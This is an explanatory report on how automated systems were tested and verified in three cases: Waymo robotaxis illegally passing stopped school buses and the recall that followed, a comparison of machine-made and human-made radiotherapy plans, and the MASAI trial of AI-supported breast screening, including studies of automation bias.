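The car's speed before braking mattered at least as much. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it from 15 mph under the same braking (17² − 6² = 253, and 15² = 225). At 15 mph, it would have stopped before reaching the child if it had braked just as hard from the same place. Waymo's comparison assumes the human driver starts at the same speed, so it doesn't test whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars should behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they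 keep to speed limits.

### How the school-bus violations came to light

When an American school bus stops to load or unload children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm from its side. Drivers must stop and wait until it has finished. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report, and judged from Waymo's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before.

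Austin's school district found many more cases. It had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, School Transportation News reported, and was using them to catch drivers who passed illegally. After the Atlanta incident, the district's police reviewed the video and found that Waymo cars had also passed illegally. The district's assistant police chief says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that no bus driver had reported them.

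The district had documented 19 violations by 20 November, when its lawyer wrote to Waymo. The letter, quoted in Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), describes a car that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

### The software change and the recall

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This did not cause the problem until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to get out of the way. A repair to TCAS had caused the same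 kind of side effect.

Waymo's own monitoring had picked up one case on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. The Atlanta incident happened the same day, but the descriptions differ, so it may have involved a different car. Waymo only later recognised the case from its monitoring as the first known instance of the defect. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause.

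Waymo began installing corrected software on 5 November and finished on 17 November. The update prioritised waiting for a school bus over keeping out of the way. On 2 December, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the update, so the recall formally recorded the defect and required no further repair.

### Violations after the repair

The district wrote in its letter that five of the violations happened in November, after Waymo's updates. Some of those cars may not have received the new software yet, which weakens the evidence against the repair. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, the last on 14 November, three days before it finished the update.

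Later violations are harder to explain this way. By late January, Waymo's cars had committed at least four violations in Austin since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

The NTSB, which investigates accidents but cannot impose penalties, has published preliminary findings on one incident in which a Waymo car passed a school bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students in Austin on 12 January. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

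This failure differed from the one in the recall. The car had stopped and was waiting, but its software was uncertain about the bus's signals and the person it consulted gave the wrong answer. Changing the priority between two driving rules would not have prevented it. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo had met the district in December to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests the company was already working on how its cars recognise bus signals.

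The dates also point to more than one cause. Austin's count starts in the first week of classes in August, and Atlanta's count of nine starts in May, but the release that Waymo blames was not in wide use until mid-September. If some violations happened before then, the defect covered by the recall can't account for all of them.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair had been adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is surprising, because Austin had documented most of its violations by the end of November 2025. NHTSA presumably knows of incidents missing from the early Austin and Atlanta reports.

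### Waymo's reply and its crash record

Waymo told the new inquiry that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is better evidence than it had in December because it covers about eight months, although schools were closed for part of that time. It also implies that violations continued for months after the repair. Citations depend on a camera or police officer seeing the car, and the case that Waymo's monitoring found on 22 September did not lead to a citation.

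Waymo also stresses that none of the school-bus incidents caused a collision. But if cars pass two dozen stopped buses without hitting anyone, the chance of a collision on each pass could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. The real figure is probably far lower, since the cars' sensors were still scanning for pedestrians, but two dozen passes are too few to show that.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That could well be true, but there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per stopped bus encountered. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses each car had encountered.

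Waymo claims to have reduced accidents involving pedestrians by 92%, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. BGR also cites an Ars Technica review of reports that Waymo had to file with regulators. The review found that human drivers had caused the vast majority of the reported accidents. Both results may be accurate, but they cover driving in general. They are weak evidence of how safely the cars behave around school buses, which account for a tiny part of that driving.

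### Which step of the loop failed

Detection was slow but worked. Waymo's monitoring found one case within days of the faulty release coming into wide use, and its engineers found the cause the next month. However, NHTSA learned of the problem only through a media report, and Austin's violations were discovered because the school district had cameras for another purpose.

The two published tests described above would probably have missed the problem. The NIEON comparison counts collisions, and there were none. The rater score covers only five seconds, so a car that stopped correctly for a bus and drove off ten seconds later could get full marks. The dataset's rules for finding scenes with special vehicles mention only emergency vehicles. In one sample scene, steering round a bus is rated the best choice, with a score of 10, but this would be illegal if the bus were a school bus with its stop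 arm out. Waymo presumably has other, unpublished tests.

The law is clear, so nobody had to debate whether the behaviour was wrong. On 12 January, a human misjudged what the bus was doing. The repair addressed the cause Waymo had found, but it seems to have been too narrow, since cars continued to pass stopped buses.

Verification looks like the weakest step, though federal investigators have not yet reached a conclusion. It first failed in August, when Waymo released software that made its cars worse around school buses. Engineers might have caught this with the ACAS X team's method, by running the old and new software on the same recorded bus encounters and inspecting every case where only the new version failed to stop.

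It seems to have failed again after the repair. Waymo's recall report refers to "successful validation" before the update, and the company said in December that the update was sufficient. The 12 citations it linked to the defect came over about seven weeks, or roughly one every four days. Under the rule that a test must last three times the average interval between failures, about 13 days without a violation would be good evidence that the rate had fallen. Showing a tenfold reduction would take more than four months, and longer if schools were closed for part of it. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, 18 days after it finished the update.

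The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children board and leave buses until it could show that the cars would obey the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed the repair was enough. In two other recalls in 2026, Waymo did restrict service while working on a repair. It stopped driving on freeways after cars entered closed construction zones, according to NHTSA, and limited driving in bad weather because cars could enter flooded roads.

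Taking its cars off the road during school hours would have removed the risk, but Waymo would have had no evidence of whether the repair worked. It could have tested the repair safely by running the cars at those hours with a trained driver at the wheel, ready to brake if the car began to pass a stopped bus.

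## Radiotherapy plans: machine-made and human-made plans compared

Waymo's raters scored paths that no car was going to drive, but McIntosh and colleagues at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto tested whether experts choose differently when their choice decides a patient's treatment (*Nature Medicine*, 2021). Oncologists compared machine-made and human-made radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer, first for patients who had finished treatment and then for patients who were about to start.

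### What a plan has to balance

A radiotherapy plan sets the position, shape and strength of the beams that treat a tumour. The prostate lies against the bladder and rectum, so a dose high enough to destroy a prostate tumour can injure both. According to *ARCHERY* (Aggarwal, Court and colleagues, 2023), a doctor takes two to three hours to outline the tumour and nearby organs on a CT scan, and a physicist or specialist planner takes up to half a day more to arrange the beams.

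Planners already use an optimiser to arrange the beams. A simple cost function might be

cost = w₁ × average (shortfall in target)² + w₂ × average (excess in rectum)² + w₃ × average (excess in bladder)²

The target is the region that should receive the full dose. The shortfall is how far the dose at each point falls below the prescribed dose, and the excess is how far it rises above a safe limit. People choose the three weights.

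Suppose the prescription is 60 gray (the unit of radiation dose) and two plans give the rectum and bladder identical doses. Plan A gives every part of the target 59 gray, so its average squared shortfall is 1² = 1. Plan B gives 99% of the target the full 60 gray but the other 1% only 50, so its average squared shortfall is also 0.01 × 10² = 1. The two plans therefore get the same score, whatever the weights. An oncologist would probably choose plan A, because cancer cells could survive in the 1% that plan B underdoses.

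Clinicians also look at a dose–volume histogram, a curve showing how much of an organ receives at least a given dose. The curve would show that the cold spot exists, but not whether it is at the edge of the target or in the middle of the tumour. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* that different plans can have nearly the same curve, and that clinicians often judge a plan by its "look", such as how steeply the dose falls off outside the target.

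### The Toronto comparison

The Toronto software learned from peer-reviewed plans for 99 earlier prostate patients. According to the hospital network's own account, UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), the software compares thousands of features of a new patient's scan and organ outlines with those of the 99, finds the most similar patients and infers a treatment from theirs. Unlike Lepird, who inferred weights from experts' choices between designs, the Toronto team did not need weights, because the earlier plans already contained the compromises that experts had accepted.

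Specialist radiation therapists made a competing plan for each patient in the usual way. The oncologists did not know which plan was which. They judged both by the same criteria, said whether each was acceptable, and chose one. Ridley, in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, gives the results for each phase, with 50 patients in each:

| | Patients already treated | Patients awaiting treatment | Both phases |
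|---|---|---|---|
| Machine plans rated acceptable | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Machine plan chosen over human plan | 83% | 61% | 72% |

The median time for the whole planning process fell from 118 hours to 47. Alejandro Berlin, an oncologist on the team, said in a talk that the planning itself fell only from about 60 minutes to about 10 (UroToday, *ASTRO 2022*, 2022), so most of the saving was probably waiting time.

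The widely quoted 72% figure averages real choices with hypothetical ones. The figure for real choices was 61%, but with only about 50 choices, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 47% to 75%, so it isn't clearly different from an even split. The machine plans were quick to produce and usually acceptable, but the evidence that oncologists preferred them comes mainly from the phase in which their choices didn't affect treatment.

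### Why the preference fell

The fall of 22 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. Hospital Healthcare Europe gives a p-value of 0.02, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about one time in fifty if the true rates were the same. The size of the fall is much less certain, and anything from about 5 to 39 points would fit the data.

The machine plans do not seem to have got worse. The drop in acceptability from 92% to 86% is well within chance for groups of this size. Berlin also reported that the machine plan was superior in about 80% of cases in both phases. In those cases, the oncologists chose it 92% of the time for past patients and 71% of the time for patients awaiting treatment. UroToday's report doesn't say how superiority was judged. If it was judged by a measure of dose, the oncologists may have seen a fault that the measure didn't cover.

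Thomas Purdie, a medical physicist who led the work with McIntosh, thinks habit was responsible. In *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), he says when the two plans were of similar quality, physicians seem to have gone back to the kind they had used before. This could happen even with perfect blinding, because an oncologist can find a plan unfamiliar without knowing who or what made it.

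The oncologists and patients also differed between the phases. Seven oncologists took part in the first phase and nine in the second, so a couple of more conservative reviewers could explain some of the drop. A better test would have the same oncologists judge the same pairs twice, first for actual treatment and then, months later, as an exercise.

McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a change in the physicians' perception and preference. This is plausible, but it doesn't show which set of choices was better. A doctor who is responsible for the result may examine a plan more closely and notice a real problem, or may just be more cautious.

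Later use of the plans fits the habit explanation a little better. The hospital adopted machine plans for most of its prostate patients, and Berlin said oncologists had chosen them for about 80% of more than 100 later patients. Real faults would not disappear as doctors got used to the plans. But the team also kept refining the system, so better plans may explain part of the rise. The software took about six months to build, and UHN reports that getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch Laboratories, the planning-software company that licenses the technology, which is another reason to want results from elsewhere.

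### Patients unlike the earlier ones

A model that works by finding similar past patients will perform poorly for someone who resembles none of them. If an anatomical feature occurs in one patient in a hundred, there is a 37% chance that none of 99 past patients had it (0.99⁹⁹). Even if one did, a single example gives the model little to learn from.

Researchers have often dealt with this by not using the software for unusual patients. The same Toronto centre tested a model for brain tumours in *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning* (Tsang, Tsui and colleagues, 2024). It excluded patients whose tumours extended into the eye socket, below the base of the skull or outside the bone, because the training set had no such cases and the model could not plan them acceptably. In prostate cancer, *A rule‐based, feedback‐driven framework for fully automated prostate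 VMAT planning* excludes patients whose bowel touches the prostate, who need a separate program. These rules are sensible, but they catch only anatomy already known to be difficult.

For each of the 61 brain patients who did qualify, an oncologist chose between one machine plan and one or two human plans, all unlabelled, and the choice again decided the treatment. The oncologists chose the machine plan for 22 patients, close to the 21 that random picking would give. They rated 54 of 58 machine plans and 103 of 110 human plans acceptable. The machine plans took about 46 minutes less to make. They gave healthy brain tissue about 1 gray less on average, but gave the lenses of the eyes slightly more. Tsang and colleagues could not say whether the lower brain dose would make a difference to patients.

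They also checked the blinding by asking oncologists to guess which plan came from the machine. The oncologists were right 28 times out of 58, or 48% (the paper prints 51.7%), compared with about 35% expected by chance. The published p-value is 0.084, but testing 28 correct guesses against the chance rate gives about 0.04. Some oncologists could probably recognise the machine's style, which could have biased the comparison in either direction.

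### A larger test in six hospitals

Aggarwal and colleagues designed the ARCHERY trial for countries with too few specialists to plan treatment for everyone who needs it. The trial's software outlines organs and arranges beams for cancers of the cervix, prostate, and head and neck. Six public hospitals in India, Jordan, Malaysia and South Africa took part. Every patient was treated using the hospital's own human-made plan, so a bad machine plan could not hurt anyone.

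Two experienced oncologists independently judge whether each set of machine-drawn outlines is acceptable, and a third settles any disagreement. A program checks the radiation doses against fixed limits. If a plan breaks a limit, two experts decide whether there is a good reason, such as a very large tumour.

This saves experts a lot of time, but a misplaced cold spot could get through if the plan meets every limit. People also need to review the outlines, because if the software draws the rectum in the wrong place, the program will calculate the dose to the wrong tissue and may pass a dangerous plan.

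The first results came in 2026. According to ecancer's *ESTRO 2026* (2026), the software planned treatment to a high standard in more than 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cancer cases, and took just over an hour to complete a process that can take weeks. King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) describes these results as pre-publication and lists those for head and neck cancer as due later in the year.

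Both announcements call a rate of 85% suitable for routine use, but the trial's protocol set a higher standard. Aggarwal and colleagues had expected 95% and wanted enough patients to show that the true rate was above 90%. They thought clinicians would be unlikely to accept a rate such as 80%. If the trial included the planned 330 or so prostate patients, a result of 85% puts the true rate between about 81% and 89%.

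About one prostate plan in seven therefore did not pass review. Hospitals that lack specialists would still need them to find these plans before treatment, though checking a plan takes much less time than making one. The protocol did not measure how many of the hospitals' own plans would have passed the same review, so the 85% pass rate is not enough to judge whether the software is worse than the people it would replace.

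### What "acceptable" means

The share of plans that doctors find acceptable depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, three doctors each reviewed a machine plan and a human plan for each of 20 patients, giving 60 reviews of each kind of plan. They approved the machine plan for treatment in 58 reviews and the human plan in 55. On a five-point scale, however, they rated the machine plan unacceptable in 4 reviews and the human plan in 12. So in at least seven reviews, a doctor approved a human plan but also rated it unacceptable.

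"Acceptable" may also include plans that need a lot of work. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence in Brachytherapy*, which covers treatment with radioactive seeds that doctors place inside the body, describes a system with 90% acceptable plans, of which 60% needed minor changes and 30% major ones. If these are shares of all the plans, they add up to the full 90%, so no plan was usable without changes. In ARCHERY, a plan that needs major edits counts as unacceptable.

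The effect of editing automated plans varies with the type of cancer. Baroudi and colleagues describe a study in which planners refined automated plans by hand. The refinements made no significant difference to the dose that healthy organs received in prostate and lung cancer plans, but in head and neck plans they reduced it enough to matter clinically. The researchers used this finding to improve their model. Such edits give designers a useful record of where the software falls short and by how much.

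Reviewers also disagree with each other. In another study that Baroudi and colleagues cite, three physicians chose between 20 pairs of head and neck plans and were unanimous on only half. Random choices would be unanimous a quarter of the time. In the other half, the physicians split two to one, so only one of the three possible pairs of physicians agreed. Averaged over all 20 choices, two physicians agreed about two-thirds of the time. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists gave matching answers at a similar rate, in 11 of 16 cases, although they considered every automated plan acceptable. With this much disagreement, a modest preference for one kind of plan could depend on who reviewed the plans.

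Missed errors are a more serious problem than differences in taste. Baroudi and colleagues report a test in which researchers added simulated errors to the plans that physicians discuss at peer review meetings. The physicians missed 45% of the errors. If 20 plans in 1,000 contained a serious error, review at that rate would catch 11 and miss 9. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would leave about 4, but more if both reviewers tended to miss the same errors. Review may also become less careful once staff know that a plan comes from a system they trust, and blinded studies can't measure this automation bias.

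### From approval to benefit

Patients want a cure with few side effects, and an oncologist choosing a plan can only predict which one will achieve that. Aggarwal and colleagues chose not to collect outcomes, partly because nobody received the machine plans and partly because they expected no important differences among plans that met the standards. The second reason depends on the standards capturing what matters to patients, which an outcome study would test.

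Baroudi and colleagues cite a re-analysis of an earlier prostate cancer trial, in which researchers used past plans to predict how much of the dose to the rectum planners could have avoided. They estimated that about 43% of patients had an avoidable increase of more than five percentage points in their risk of lasting rectal damage. These are a model's estimates rather than injuries that doctors observed, but they suggest that human plans leave room for improvement.

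Researchers have begun to study how patients fare with machine-made plans. *Clinical Outcomes for Standard of Care Machine Learning Prostate Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Winter, Conroy and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract from the Toronto group, covers patients who received machine planning as standard care. In the United States, Mayo Clinic's *Randomized Evaluation of Machine Learning Assisted Radiation Treatment Planning* randomly assigned patients with head and neck cancer to machine-assisted or standard planning to compare side effects and how patients said they felt. Random assignment matters because oncologists may otherwise choose machine plans mostly for straightforward cases, and those patients would do better anyway. The registry lists the trial as completed.

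FindATrial's *Evaluating machine learning in radiation treatment planning for head and neck cancer* gives an estimated enrolment of 204 patients at six sites. If half received machine-assisted plans and half received standard plans, and 40% of the standard group had a particular side effect, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 22% in the machine-assisted group, but would probably miss a fall to 35%. A planning error that harms one patient in 500 would have less than a one in five chance of occurring among the 102 patients with machine-assisted plans.

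## Breast screening: deciding which scans get a second reader

Oncologists in Toronto reviewed every radiotherapy plan before treatment. Breast screening programmes have far more cases, and nearly all of them are normal. In a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software gave each breast scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers without AI. Its final results came out in January 2026.

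### Why two radiologists read each scan

About 67 of every 10,000 women who had the usual screening in MASAI had a breast cancer found at screening or in the two years or so afterwards. A radiologist who cleared every scan would be right 99.3% of the time and find none of these cancers. Screening programmes therefore measure sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom screening detects, separately from specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it clears. A false positive is a woman recalled for more tests who turns out not to have cancer.

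To calculate sensitivity, a programme has to estimate how many cancers it missed. It uses the number of interval cancers, which are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round. In the women who had the usual screening, screening found 262 cancers and there were 93 interval cancers, so the sensitivity was 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%.

Some interval cancers don't result from a mistake, because the tumour was invisible on the scan or started growing afterwards. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even with hindsight, radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 31% of cases.

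European guidelines recommend two readers because one person can overlook a cancer that another would notice. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite an estimate that a second reader adds 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 2,300 extra readings. That is a lot of work when many countries are short of readers, so it makes sense to save second readings for the scans where they are most likely to help.

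### How the risk score sorted the scans

The MASAI trial used Transpara, a program trained on more than 200,000 examinations, including earlier scans on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer. The program scores each scan from 1 to 10, and its makers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only 7.2% of the Swedish scans scored 10, so fewer women had a second reader than the calibration implied. If the program failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the scan as usual.

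Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the scan and switched them on. The program gave an extra label to roughly the riskiest 1% of scans. The investigators told radiologists to recall women whose scans had this label unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists made every final decision and could refer difficult scans to a meeting of two colleagues.

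Lång and colleagues reported how the cancers were distributed among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | one | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8 or 9 | one | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 7% of scans with the top score contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. This probably overstates how well the program performs, because the radiologists knew the scores and may have looked harder at the high ones. The table also leaves out any low-scoring cancer that the single reader missed.

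Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to influence their decisions. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm, and a high score to make them less likely to overlook a cancer. The radiologists still used their own judgement, recalling only 189 of the 490 women with the extra label. Of those 189, 136 had cancer.

### Results per 10,000 women

The figures below come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The analysis covered 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other group.

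| Per 10,000 women | AI and one or two readers | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 11,547 | 20,747 |
| Women recalled | 209 | 194 |
| Cancers found at screening | 63.7 | 49.6 |
| False positives | 146 | 145 |
| Interval cancers | 15.5 | 17.6 |

The AI arrangement cut readings by 44%. Nobody measured the time saved, but it would be about 184 hours per 10,000 women at the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Radiologists also found 29% more cancers with almost no increase in false positives. The increase in detection is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 51%.

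The result for interval cancers is much less certain. Despite its title, Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports 12% fewer with AI. But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces them.

The investigators aimed to show that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% just met that standard. They had chosen the 20% margin with the reduction in work in mind. That margin means accepting up to 3.5 more interval cancers per 10,000 women in exchange for 9,200 fewer readings. The ACAS X engineers made a similar judgement when they set the penalty for an alert.

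Screening found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only two fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Unless the difference is due to chance, the other 12 would have come to light more than two years later, or never. Finding a dangerous cancer years earlier could save a woman's life, but overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have harmed her, leads to needless treatment.

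The types of cancer found are mixed evidence of overdiagnosis. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers that Hernström and colleagues counted, 33 were of the lowest grade. But radiologists also found 16 triple-negative cancers, a type with a poorer outlook, compared with 6 in the other group. They did not find more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be overdiagnosed.

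Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but an overdiagnosed cancer raises sensitivity as much as a dangerous one, so this does not show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. The next screening round should give better evidence. If the AI group then has fewer cancers, and especially fewer advanced ones, the extra cancers were mostly ones that would otherwise have been found later.

Larger programmes, which did not use random assignment, have reported similar gains. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose with AI support from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in a German study of 463,094 women, and from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark's national programme.

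### What the trial can and cannot separate

MASAI tested a combination that included the program, its cut-off, the marks, the instructions and the radiologists. Because the trial used random assignment, it is reasonable to attribute the extra cancers found to this combination, but not to any one part of it. The marks may have drawn attention to small tumours, or the high scores may have made radiologists more careful. To separate these two effects, investigators would need more groups, such as one in which two radiologists saw the marks on every scan and another in which the score sorted the scans but nobody saw any marks.

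The trial also doesn't show how well a single radiologist would have done without AI, because it had no group where one radiologist read each scan unaided. Sixteen radiologists from one unit read all the scans and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. This kept differences in skill from favouring either group, but the radiologists always knew whether they had AI support. Only those with more than two years' experience could read scans without a second reader.

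The increase in cancers found was 20% in the safety analysis and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the program and came to trust it more. This could be true, but the difference these figures imply between the earlier and later women could easily arise by chance.

Evidence about AI working alone has to come from other studies. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's program on 115,973 past scans from Britain's National Health Service. The program's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and it flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. These sensitivities are lower than MASAI's partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, which gave more cancers time to appear.

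When the researchers ran Google's program alongside live screening at 12 sites, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the scans differed from the earlier ones. A hospital that copies MASAI's cut-off of 10 could therefore send a very different share of its scans to a second reader. MASAI used only one program and one make of scanner, so results may differ with others.

### What happens to a cancer with a low score

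In MASAI, one radiologist still read every low-scoring scan, but that radiologist had seen the reassuring score and, for scores below 8, got no marks from the program. If the extra cancers that second readers find are spread across the scores like other cancers, about 15% of them would be in scans scoring 1 to 9, and having no second reader for those scans would mean missing less than one cancer per 10,000 women. The real loss could be larger, because a cancer that one radiologist overlooks is probably faint, and the program may give it a low score for the same reason.

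Interval cancers give some idea of how often this happens. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of Transpara gave the top score to 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. AuntMinnie's *AI gives high risk scores to nearly 40% of breast cancers* reports a figure of 39.4% for interval cancers in Norwegian data. Under MASAI's rule, the scans of more than half of the women with interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader.

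*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of the program gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers as before, 44.5%. Many of the remaining interval cancers may be impossible to find on a mammogram, as the Swiss review suggests.

A top score doesn't guarantee detection either. If 45% of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's standard group would have scored 10, the AI arrangement would have sent about 42 of them to two radiologists with a warning. Yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. That difference is highly uncertain, but it suggests that radiologists cleared many women whose scans had scored high.

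Screening with AI may be worse at finding invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a scan. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 of them, compared with 40 in the other group. This was the only major type found less often in the AI group, though the difference could be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues also cite an earlier study that did not support the idea that the program gives lobular cancers lower scores.

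Lång told Allegretto that her team is running the program on the standard group's scans, which had two readers and no AI. The team can then compare women with low scores in both groups to see whether those with a single reader had more missed cancers. It is also reviewing the interval cancers to find out which were visible in retrospect.

Some researchers want to go further and let software clear low-risk scans. Doing this for scores of 1 to 7 in MASAI would have avoided about two-thirds of the remaining readings in the safety analysis. The six cancers that radiologists found in those scans, or 1.5 per 10,000 women screened, could have gone undetected. *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*, by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, describes AITIC, a Spanish trial of this approach.

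Follow-up for interval cancers covers every woman with a clear screening result, whatever her score. Waymo's researchers had no such check on the driving their search rejected. Giving a random sample of low-scoring scans a second reading would provide an earlier warning, but only if the sample were very large.

Waiting for interval cancers delays a trial's results. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the results came out more than three years later. The trial had used version 1.7 of Transpara, and by then researchers in Norway were studying version 2.1. Lång and colleagues planned to store the scans so they could test later versions on them. These tests would show how the scores change, but not how radiologists would have responded to the new scores and marks.

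### When radiologists follow a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one should question it. Lång and colleagues saw no sign that it had done harm in MASAI, because false positives did not rise. But this only addresses errors in which a radiologist accepts a false alarm. A radiologist who accepts a false reassurance misses a cancer, and false positives may even fall. The interval cancer results are better evidence about missed cancers, and they make a large overall harm unlikely. However, better detection among high-scoring scans could still hide extra misses among low-scoring ones.

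*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the bias directly. In the study, 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

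| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still misclassified most scans when the AI suggested the wrong category. The effect is too large to dismiss, but the percentages don't measure missed cancers, because a radiologist can choose the wrong category and still recall the woman. The study also compared different scans, so some of the gap could be because the scans with wrong suggestions were harder.

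*Automation bias in action*, a newer experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, avoided this problem by having ten readers from the British screening programme read the same scans with and without AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and the researchers tracked their eye movements. The readers first read the scans unaided, then six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The final set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed.

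AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results, published in *Radiology* in July 2026. For cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Any memory of the first session should have helped them in the second, so it can't explain the fall.

Their eye movements changed only slightly on these cases. They fixated on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Such small changes seem unlikely to account for the whole drop, so the readers may have looked at some of the cancers and decided they were harmless.

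False alarms did less damage. On normal scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. In one example, six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman when they read her scan unaided, but only two did when the AI showed three marks with scores of 35% or less. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

This was a small pilot, and two-thirds of its cases were cancers, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Its results are compatible with MASAI's, because an AI can improve screening overall while making its own misses harder for people to catch. Suppose an AI misses 15 of every 100 cancers. At the pilot's rates, readers would find about 11 of those 15 unaided and 6 with the AI. They would make up for the loss of about five cancers if the AI raised their detection of the other 85 by about six percentage points.

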